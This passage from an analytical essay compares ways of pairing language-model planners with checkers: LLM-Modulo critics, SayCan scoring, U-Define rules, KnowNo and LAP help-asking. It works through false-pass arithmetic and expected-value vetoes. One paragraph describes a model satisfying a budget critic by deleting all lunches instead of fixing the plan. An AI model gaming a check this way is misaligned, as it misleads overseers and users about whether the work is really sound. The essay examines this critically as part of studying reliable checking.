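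The critics came from the benchmarks' own scoring code, so an accepted plan was correct almost by definition. The tests measure how often a language model finds an acceptable plan within ten rounds, but they couldn't detect critics' errors, such as accepting a bad plan.

The researchers found one error in the scoring code. It compared each proposed meeting time with a single stored answer, although some calendars had several valid times. Used as a critic, the original code would have rejected some valid times, so the researchers changed it to accept all of them.

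The task about meeting friends may allow a false pass. The aim is to meet as many friends as possible, but the paper describes the task's one content critic as checking only for conflicts of time and place. If that description is complete, the critic would accept a plan to meet one friend even when there was time to meet five.

On the calendar task, GPT-4o-mini did consistently worse when the feedback was only that the proposed time didn't work. Naming the first error worked about as well as listing them all. Asking for several solutions in each round raised its success rate from 61.6% to 87.4%, but the growing tree of proposals requires many more calls to the model.

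On the travel task, the researchers also tried deleting refused accommodation from the next prompt. For example, if a flat requires a seven-night stay and the trip lasts five nights, the next prompt omits that flat. The refusal then works much like a mask. In that experiment, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 21.1% to 36.1%, but GPT-4o-mini's barely changed.

### Can language models plan after all?

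The results of Corrêa and colleagues, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best conventional planner, directly contradict the claim that language models cannot plan. The researchers also repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string:

| Model | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 of 360 | 231 of 360 |
| GPT-5 | 205 of 360 | 152 of 360 |
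| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 of 360 | 93 of 360 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 of 360 | 0 of 360 |

Kambhampati and colleagues took poor performance on problems with disguised names as a sign that language models retrieve half-remembered plans instead of working them out. In their tests without critics, no model solved more than 26 of 600 such problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 31 of 45 Blocks World tasks with random names, and that set includes much larger tasks.

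Memory may still have helped. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized four of the eight types of task, including Blocks World, from their structure. But it never recognized the other four, and on those it solved only seven fewer tasks in total with the random names.

Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that a system that takes the same time to produce every token can't be reasoning in a principled way, since some questions need far more work than others. The argument is much weaker against models that write out long reasoning before they answer. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro used substantially more reasoning tokens on the tasks with random names, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536.

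There is still a case for an outside checker after these results, because Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 of the 360 tasks without a valid plan. Conventional planners also run on a single processor core and typically solve tasks in seconds, so they are the better choice when the problem is already in PDDL. Corrêa and colleagues ran VAL once per plan and sent no errors back, so their study doesn't show how much the LLM-Modulo loop would add to a reasoning model.

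Progress may also be uneven. Huang and colleagues gave their smaller models 1,040 planning questions in eight categories. Larger models and longer reasoning improved performance on whether an action is possible and whether a plan works, but made little difference on which states the agent can ever reach or which facts must become true on the way to a goal. If this pattern extends to larger models, a proposer could get good at writing executable steps while remaining poor at recognizing an impossible goal. The loop would then use all its rounds on tasks with no solution, wasting computation and creating danger if the critics sometimes accept bad plans.

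### Ten chances for a bad plan

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the language model's plans are good, and that the checker accepts every good plan and 5% of the bad ones. Of 1,000 proposed plans, all 50 good ones pass, and so do 47.5 of the 950 bad ones on average. About 49% of the accepted plans are therefore bad, even though the checker rejects 95% of bad plans.

In general, if g is the share of good proposals and f is the share of bad ones that pass, the bad share of accepted plans is:

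(1 − g) × f / (g + (1 − g) × f)

Each attempt also has a (1 − g) × (1 − f) chance of refusal, which is 90.25% in this example. If the program stops at the first accepted plan and the tries are independent, the possible outcomes are:

| Outcome | 5% good, one try | 5% good, ten tries | 50% good, one try | 50% good, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good plan accepted | 5% | 33% | 50% | 95% |
| Bad plan accepted | 4.8% | 31% | 2.5% | 4.8% |
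| No plan accepted | 90% | 36% | 47.5% | Under 0.1% |

The share of accepted plans that are bad stays the same however many times the system tries, at about 49% with the weak proposer. More tries make the system more likely to accept a plan, good or bad. After one try, it usually ends without a plan, which is disappointing but safe. After ten tries, it has accepted a bad plan about 31% of the time.

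A better proposer lowers the share of accepted plans that are bad, even if the checker stays the same. When half the proposals are good, that share is only about 5%. A better checker also lowers it. With the weak proposer, cutting the false pass rate from 5% to 0.5% brings the share down to about 9%. Unlimited repetition is safe only if the checker is sound, meaning its false pass rate is exactly zero.

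Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this problem in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (previously titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*). They had language models write short programs, used each benchmark's ordinary tests as the checker, and then ran a much larger set of tests on the programs that passed. One task asked for only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also rounded decimals down to whole numbers, but it passed the ordinary tests because they contained no decimals.

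Weaker models produced more of these false passes. For some, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt. Such a model can't match GPT-4o however many times it tries, because more attempts don't make its accepted programs more reliable. The models in this study are now old, but the argument applies to any proposer paired with an imperfect checker.

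Stroebl and colleagues list the travel-planning critics as imperfect, while Gundawar and colleagues call them sound. Both descriptions are defensible. Even if the critics enforce their written constraints without error, a traveller can have needs that no constraint covers.

### When the tries are not independent

The ten-try calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of being good, whatever happened before. This can fail in several ways.

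A language model that receives the same prompt and always picks the most probable token normally writes the same plan every time. Ten tries are then equivalent to one, so the chance of accepting a bad plan stays at 4.8%. Gundawar and colleagues used a temperature of 0 in their scheduling tests, so the changes between rounds came mainly from the feedback in the prompt.

Tasks also differ in difficulty. Easy tasks usually pass early, so a task that reaches the third attempt is probably hard, and a larger share of the accepted answers to hard tasks is wrong. Stroebl and colleagues model this with values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B. It succeeded on 87% of attempts at easy tasks, which made up 58% of all tasks, and on 13% of attempts at hard ones. The tests accepted a quarter of wrong programs. With these values, about 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with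 42% on the second and 58% on the third.

The best number of attempts therefore depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the second attempt is still worthwhile in this model, but the third does more harm than good on average. If a wrong program does twice as much harm, the system should stop after one attempt. In the experiments, when the harm was four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four language models shown. The effect was much weaker for some language models, including the Code Llama family, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

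The most important difference in LLM-Modulo is feedback, which is meant to make each attempt depend on the last. Stroebl and colleagues drew separate samples without feedback, so their results don't measure its effect. A good explanation can raise the share of proposed plans that are good. If that share rises from 5% to 50%, the share of accepted plans that are bad falls from about 49% to 5%.

But feedback can also lead the language model to pass the critic without fixing the plan. Suppose a critic rejects a trip plan for exceeding the budget, and the language model deletes all the lunches. The budget critic now accepts the plan, and unless someone has written another critic that requires meals, the plan passes without lunches. In this case, the false pass rate rises with each round.

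A critic's errors can also be related. A critic that lacks a rule will wrongly accept the same plan every time, whereas if its errors were random, checking accepted plans a second time would catch most of the bad ones. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest varying the prompts to get a wider range of plans. This makes a good plan easier to find, but if the set of critics is incomplete, it probably also makes it easier to find a bad plan that they all accept.

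### U-Define: letting users sort the requirements

In the travel tests, researchers chose which requirements became critics. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let users choose. Someone planning a family holiday might set a hard rule that the children wear flotation devices in the water and a soft rule that the days have a relaxed pace.

A language model translates each hard rule into temporal logic, then back into English so that the user can accept or delete it. GPT-4 writes three candidate plans and converts each into a formal model. A model checker, a program that searches such a model for violations, then lists the hard rules each plan breaks. For the soft rules, GPT-4 gives each plan one to five stars with an explanation.

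This is close to the division of authority in LLM-Modulo, but the user makes the final choice. U-Define displays all three plans, including those that break hard rules, and puts the plans with the fewest violations first. Hard rules therefore serve as warnings and affect the ranking, but they don't veto plans. Counting violations treats all hard rules alike, so a plan that only omits the flotation devices would rank above one that breaks two minor rules about luggage.

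Lee and colleagues report 83% accuracy for translating rules and 97% for converting plans. These figures measure how closely the text matched translations that the researchers wrote by hand. They don't measure how often an error in a formal rule defeats an exact check, which can happen here as it can with Safety Chip. One rule required someone to give the cook a snack during cooking. The translated formula looked similar to the correct one but required only that the cook get a snack at some point, so a snack the night before would satisfy it.

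A rule can give wrong results if its name for an event never appears in the plans. Every plan then fails the rule if it requires the event and passes if it forbids the event.

### What users made of hard and soft rules

Twelve people tried four versions of U-Define, with soft and hard rules, only soft rules, only hard rules, or neither. They rated the version with both significantly higher than the one with neither on performance, usefulness and satisfaction, and they needed to make fewer corrections with it.

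The comparison with soft rules alone is less favourable to formal checking. Participants made fewer corrections when they had both types of rule, but their ratings didn't differ significantly. With only twelve participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference. It also measured participants' opinions of the plans, not whether the final plans obeyed the rules.

Participants found having both hard and soft rules significantly more useful and satisfying than having hard rules alone, although they made more changes. Each formal check took about three minutes, which discouraged people from experimenting. Several used soft rules to adjust a plan after hard rules had fixed its outline. Five participants turned a preference into a hard rule when the planner kept ignoring it.

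Participants were much less forgiving when the formal check failed. Six reported greater frustration when the system misread a hard rule or missed a violation, because they had expected strict enforcement. Some also distrusted the star ratings, and one noticed that a five-star plan had broken hard rules. The judge scored only the soft rules, so a rating could be accurate and still mislead someone who took it as a rating of the whole plan.

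Six professionals, including an interior designer and a construction superintendent, then used U-Define for their own work. They relied mainly on hard rules and often left the soft ones blank. But many of their rules, such as a budget of $3,500, a minimum number of speakers or a permit that takes a month, didn't fit the checker's temporal logic. Checks failed more often than in the first study, and these users rated the system's performance lower.

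They also had trouble remembering all their rules, because they normally followed many of them without thinking. The planner lacked their background knowledge. It treated an academic year as twelve months instead of nine and set aside a week for installing a toilet, which normally takes a day. A formal check would catch such a mistake only if the user thought to write a rule about it.

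## What the seven designs share and where they differ

In all seven designs, a language model proposes and another component checks, but the checkers have different information and different powers:

| Design | What the checker knows | Is a refusal absolute? | What follows a refusal | Who prevails in a sharp disagreement | Effective objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | The estimated chance that a skill works now | Only when the affordance score is zero | The skill with the next-highest product wins | The component with the larger score ratio | The likeliest progress on the next step, ignoring the cost of failure |
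| Grounded Decoding | How well an unfinished command fits the scene, the user's tastes and a list of hazardous words | No, the safety factor is small but finite | The penalized word can still win | The language model, if it is confident enough | The most probable feasible command, with a price on hazards |
| Text2Motion | The chance that every step of a plan works, and how much eight estimates disagree | Yes, for unreliable estimates and missed goals | The program tries other plans, then searches step by step | The checker, among plans that reach the language model's goals | The easiest way to reach a listed goal |
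| CAPE | Hand-written preconditions and the state of the room | Yes | The language model gets the reason and proposes a correction | The checker on the refused step, the language model on its replacement | A plausible sequence of permitted steps |
| Precondition mask with search | Hand-written action rules and facts from exploration | Yes | The search continues among the remaining actions | The checker on each action, the search on the plan | The first permitted plan found that meets the formal goal |
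| Safety Chip | Rules about the order of events, and what the robot has done | Yes | The language model gets an explanation, or the robot stops | The checker | The request, within the rules and with any duties they add |
| LLM-Modulo | Whether a complete plan meets each critic's requirement | Yes, for hard critics | The language model gets the objections and tries again, up to a limit | The hard critics | The first plan that passes every hard critic |

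Most of these designs mix soft and hard parts. For example, Albinhassan and colleagues built a hard mask, but the search behind it uses the language model's probabilities only as a guide. The terms "soft" and "hard" therefore describe individual checks better than whole systems.

A veto also gives the checker less control than it seems to, because the language model usually writes the candidates and often the goal.

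### The same veto with a different follow-up

With the same checker, CAPE's language model recovered from far more errors when it received an explanation than when the program tried the next-best action.

Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, report a similar effect in programming. Their method takes several candidate answers from a language model, discards those that fail any hard check, and ranks the rest by a weighted product of soft scores. If every candidate fails, it returns nothing. With Qwen3-Coder, this happened on four of 25 coding tasks that required code to be both correct and secure. Ramesh and Huang then sent the list of failed checks back to the model for one revision. This fixed three of the four tasks, each of which only needed a missing import, and raised the average score from 0.750 to 0.850.

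Their scoring counts an empty answer the same as broken code. With another model, DeepSeek-Coder, choosing the candidate that a language model rated highest beat the full method, but only because the full method gave no answer on 12% of the tasks. Success rates for robots usually work the same way. If the task is to deliver coffee, a robot that reports that the coffee is out of reach counts as a failure, and so does one that knocks it over. An attempt therefore never scores worse than stopping, and the results cannot show when stopping would have been better.

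### What failures and unwanted actions cost

The value of an attempt depends on five quantities:

- q, the chance that the action is what the user wants
- p, the chance that it succeeds if the robot tries it
- V, the value of a success that the user wanted
- C, the cost of a failed attempt
- W, the cost of successfully carrying out the wrong action

The language-model score estimates q, and the affordance score estimates p. (C on its own is a cost here, unlike the affordance score C(a).) If an action's chance of success doesn't depend on whether the user wants it, then:

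expected value = qpV − (1 − p)C − p(1 − q)W

When C and W are both zero, only qpV remains. V is the same for every action, so ranking actions by qpV is the same as ranking them by qp, which is the product rule. SayCan's assumption that failure has no penalty is therefore built into the rule.

If the action is certainly the right one, q is 1 and the last term disappears. Trying is then worthwhile only when

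p > C / (V + C)

This is a veto threshold set by the ratio of the harm of a failure to the benefit of a success. If the ratio is 4, the robot should try only when its chance of success is above 0.8. If the ratio is 0.1, the threshold is about 0.09. The threshold of 0.2 in the coffee example would be right if the ratio were 0.25. A designer who uses one threshold for every object assumes the same ratio for a sealed can and a full cup.

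The language-model score needs a threshold too. If the action is certain to succeed, it is worthwhile only when q is above W / (V + W).

For the coffee example, let V = 1, C = 0.1 and W = 0.5. These values are illustrative, like the scores:

| Action | q | p | Expected gain | Expected cost of failure | Expected cost of a wrong action | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the coffee | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.095 | 0.0005 | −0.05 |
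| Pick up the water | 0.015 | 0.90 | 0.0135 | 0.01 | 0.443 | −0.44 |
| Stop and report | n/a | n/a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the product rule, the robot goes after the coffee, for an expected loss of about 0.05. Under the veto with substitution, it brings the water, for an expected loss of about 0.44. Stopping is better than either. Rejecting the coffee is correct, but substituting the water makes the expected loss about nine times what it would have been if the robot had ignored the veto.

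The best choice depends on these values. If stopping itself carried a penalty above 0.05, perhaps because the user cannot get up, trying for the coffee would again be the best choice.

The product rule also treats p and q as interchangeable, which is wrong when failures and wrong actions have different costs. Suppose one action has q = 0.9 and p = 0.5, and another has q = 0.5 and p = 0.9, so both products are 0.45. With the costs above, the first action is worth 0.375 and the second 0.215, because the second is more likely to do something the user didn't want. If failures cost 0.5 and wrong actions 0.1, the order reverses, with values of about 0.20 and 0.36.

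As in the example of the cat in the dishwasher, a more skilful robot can make things worse. If the robot's chance of picking up the water rises from 0.90 to 1, the action's product rises, but its expected value falls from −0.44 to −0.48.

None of the seven designs has separate terms for C and W. Adding them would require someone to supply the values, which will often be rough. Still, roughly estimating how bad a spill would be seems better than implicitly treating the harm as zero.

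### When to ask a person

If both components strongly favour the same action, it is usually worth trying. If they disagree sharply, every action may have a negative expected value, as in the coffee example. The disagreement is a useful signal that the robot should ask.

Suppose the robot reports that the coffee is out of reach and offers water, and that the effort of answering reduces the value to the user by 0.05. If the user accepts, q for the water becomes 1 and its expected value becomes 0.89. If water is worth as much to the user as coffee, the offer is worthwhile when the user would accept it more than about 6% of the time. If the user would almost never accept, the robot should just report the problem.

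Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed a system called KnowNo that determines when to ask:

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right. The program reads off the probability of each letter.
3. Every option whose probability reaches a threshold goes into a set.
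4. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

Comparing single letters avoids a problem with scoring whole phrases, whose probabilities depend heavily on their length.

### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

KnowNo sets its threshold with conformal prediction, which the newer version of Text2Motion's veto also uses to limit errors. The designer collects example scenarios, labels the right option in each, and records the score the language model gave that option.

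Suppose the right options in nine scenarios score 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. The designer wants the set to contain the right option at least 80% of the time. With nine examples, the method puts the threshold at the second-lowest score, 0.30.

If the next scenario comes from the same source as the nine, its right option is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. Two of those places are below the threshold of 0.30, so the right option reaches the threshold 80% of the time.

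Suppose a user asks for "a drink". If the language model gives coffee 0.50, water 0.35 and stopping 0.15, the set contains coffee and water, and the robot asks which one the user wants. If the model gives coffee 0.98, the set contains only coffee, and the robot acts.

The calculation doesn't require the language model's probabilities to be accurate. Ren and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-2L, both now long outdated. GPT-3.5 was biased towards options D and E, yet 87% of its plans were right, against a target of 85%. However, it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L. With a poor language model, the method keeps its guarantee by asking for help more often.

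### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the average over many scenarios, so a robot with a target of 85% could be right 99% of the time on easy requests and much less often on hard ones. The ordinary form of the guarantee also averages over the possible sets of examples. Ren and colleagues use a stricter version, which gives a 99% probability that the target holds with the 400 examples they actually collected.

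Their guarantee extends to tasks with several steps. They treat each sequence of steps as a single example and record the lowest score that the right option received at any step. A threshold based on these scores covers the whole sequence. But the guarantee still assumes that new tasks resemble the examples, which the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes as less plausible when decisions follow one another.

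KnowNo also assumes that the person answers correctly, that the scene description is right, and that the robot can execute the chosen step. The last assumption did not always hold in the kitchen experiment. With a target of 85%, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. Without human help, the figures were 62% and 51%.

In the coffee example, a KnowNo robot would reach for the cup without asking. The language model gives the coffee 0.98, so the set contains only the coffee, and no checker reports that the attempt will probably fail. KnowNo detects uncertainty about what the user wants but not about what the robot can do.

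The questions can also become a burden. In a food-sorting task with a target of 75%, the robot asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. Help raised the completion rate from 38% to 74%, but a person had to be available for nearly every trial.

### Fewer questions with a feasibility score

Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, added a checker to this procedure. They multiply each option's language-model score by a feasibility score before applying the threshold, and they tested three ways of obtaining that score:

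- **From the scene description:** 1 if every object that the option names is present, and 0 otherwise.
- **From the camera:** an image model's average confidence that the objects are present.
- **From a prompt:** the probability that a language model answers "True" when asked whether the action is possible and safe.

LAP rules out any option with a score of 0. If two options reach the threshold and one involves a cup that isn't there, KnowNo would ask the user to choose between them, whereas LAP would remove the impossible option and carry out the other without asking.

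Using GPT-4, Mullen and Manocha compared the two methods at equal success rates. In a simulated tabletop task at a 60% success rate, the scene-description score cut the share of cases that needed help from 30.1% to 8.9%. In a real kitchen at a 70% success rate, multiplying the scene-description and prompt scores cut that share from 63% to 42%.

These results don't come with KnowNo's guarantee, because Mullen and Manocha compared curves across a wide range of thresholds instead of setting one in advance by conformal prediction. Their real robot also had no arm, so it drove to the chosen object and a person put the object in its basket. The experiment therefore tested whether the scores identified missing objects and unsafe combinations, such as a metal bowl in a microwave, but not whether they predicted failed grasps.

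A threshold on the product can still give odd results when a grasp is likely to fail. The coffee's product is 0.049 and the water's is 0.0135. With a threshold of 0.01, both drinks enter the set and the robot asks. With a threshold of 0.03, only the coffee does, so the robot reaches for a cup it will probably miss. With a threshold of 0.1, neither drink qualifies, and the robot asks in this case too. A designer could avoid this by keeping the two judgments separate, so that the robot asks if several options are plausible, or if the only plausible one has a chance of success below C / (V + C).

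False vetoes would also affect how often the robot asks for help if conformal prediction set LAP's threshold. If the feasibility score wrongly gave the right option zero in more than a fifth of the examples, an 80% target would push the threshold down to zero. Every set would then include every option, and the robot would always ask. Ren and colleagues saw a related problem in a comparison method that scored options by how often the language model chose them across 20 prompts. Sometimes the model never chose the right option, and beyond a certain point, more help no longer improved the success rate.

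Later work tries to reduce the number of questions or to calibrate a different component. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller prediction sets and reports substantially fewer requests for help. The designer still applies conformal prediction to the trained model, so the coverage guarantee remains. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to the checker, a vision-language model that judges the predicted outcomes of a robot's candidate actions. The calibration penalizes leaving out any suitable option, so that the checker asks about the user's unstated wishes instead of guessing them.

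### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to keep the language model, the checker and the tasks the same while changing only the combination rule. Such an experiment could take a checker that gives graded scores, run it once with the product rule and once with a threshold, and vary what happens after a refusal. It would also need to count spills and unwanted deliveries separately from harmless stops. The comparisons with SayCan in the work on CAPE and LLM-Planner cannot substitute for such an experiment, because their checkers apparently gave no graded scores.

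Ramesh and Huang come closest. They tested their combination of hard checks and soft scores on secure code, competitive programming, robot plans and questions about documents, and removed parts of the method one at a time. Having a language model choose the weights of the soft scores for each task did no better than weighting them equally. These weights are exponents, like α in the coffee example. Once the hard checks had removed the broken candidates, the remaining candidates' soft scores were so close that changing the weights rarely changed the winner.

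They conclude that designers should invest in reliable hard checks. Their robot results support something slightly different. Across 15 simulated scenes with plans from Qwen2.5-VL, the results were:

| How the program chose a plan | Scenes with a safe and successful plan |
|---|---|
| First plan the model wrote | 12 |
| Random plan among those that passed the hard checks | 11 |
| Full method | 13 |
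| Highest precondition score among those that passed | 13 |

The hard checks alone brought no gain here. The useful information came from the precondition score, which the researchers treated as soft. In competitive programming, too, the best method ranked the surviving candidates by a single soft score, the share of tests they passed. These results favour checks based on rules or tests over a model's opinion, but they don't show that the checks have to be vetoes, because the researchers never tested the same check both as a soft score and as a veto.

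The published formula also has a sign problem. It subtracts a multiple of log c, where c falls towards 0 as a plan gets more dangerous. Log c then becomes a large negative number, so subtracting it raises the plan's score. In one scene, including this term made the program prefer an object that wasn't fragile, so the code probably has the right sign.

*Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL* (Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl, 2026) used the same preconditions in hard and soft roles, but with agents that learned by trial and error instead of a language model. In a maze with locked doors and hidden keys, the agent without the rules succeeded 88.8% of the time. Enforcing the rules only after training gave 90.0%, training a network to imitate them gave 93.8%, and enforcing them during training as well gave 98.2%. Imitation, the soft role, therefore did better than a veto applied only after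 training, though results varied enough between runs that the difference could be chance. The enforcing program also carried out some actions itself as soon as the rules allowed them, so its results don't show the effect of vetoes alone.

Other work on learning by trial and error favours masks over penalties. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) reports that penalties worked poorly as the number of invalid actions grew, while masks continued to work well. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason. When an agent trained without a mask learns to avoid an action where it is invalid, it can also become less likely to take that action in situations it hasn't encountered, where the action may be valid. This problem arises during training, so it doesn't affect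 a language model whose parameters stay fixed.

Soft filtering sometimes scores higher than hard filtering for selecting training data. *SPAR* (2026) reports a score of 71 for a soft filter and 40 for a hard one on a large maze, where the hard filter could discard steps that connected parts of a route. The hard filter scored higher on two other simulated tasks. The two filters also used different temperatures, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the filtering rule.

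### Conditions that favour each rule

Without a direct experiment, the case for either rule rests mainly on the expected-value formula and on how the checkers behave.

The product rule works best when failures do little harm and can be reversed. If the gripper closes on air and the robot notices, it can try again or choose something else, but an unnoticed miss can ruin the rest of the task, as it can in SayCan. The rule also requires that unwanted actions do little harm, which is plausible for handing someone the wrong fruit but not for throwing away a document.

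The product rule needs only the ratios between scores to be accurate, but a threshold needs the scores near it to be accurate in absolute terms. For example, if a success gains 1 point and a failure loses 4, the threshold should be 0.8. If the checker gives a score of 0.85 to an action that actually succeeds 70% of the time, the robot will try the action and lose an average of 0.5 points, instead of gaining the 0.25 that the score implied.

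A hard veto is most attractive when the checker is sound or nearly so, as precondition rules can be in a simulator with correct facts. Learned scores are much riskier to use as a cut-off. The scorer described in *CWM* put a valid action ahead of invalid ones in 96.0% of test cases. But when it ranked all the actions available during a task, the top ten included the expert's choice at only 60% of steps, and at 50% on unfamiliar tasks. The expert's action isn't always the only good one, so the rate of harmful false vetoes may be lower than these figures suggest. Even so, a program that discarded everything outside the top ten would often lose the action it needed, however high a probability the language model gave that action.

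The system also needs a safe response when the checker vetoes an action. A robot standing at a counter can safely stop, but one holding a hot pan needs a prepared fallback, such as putting the pan down. If the program instead keeps requesting new proposals, an imperfect checker has more chances to accept a bad one.

For a prohibition, a veto that still allows the system to stop also avoids the problem of penalties cancelling out in Grounded Decoding. A kitchen robot could therefore use a hard veto for knives, use a threshold for cups based on how bad a spill would be, and ask the user when it cannot tell which cup is theirs.
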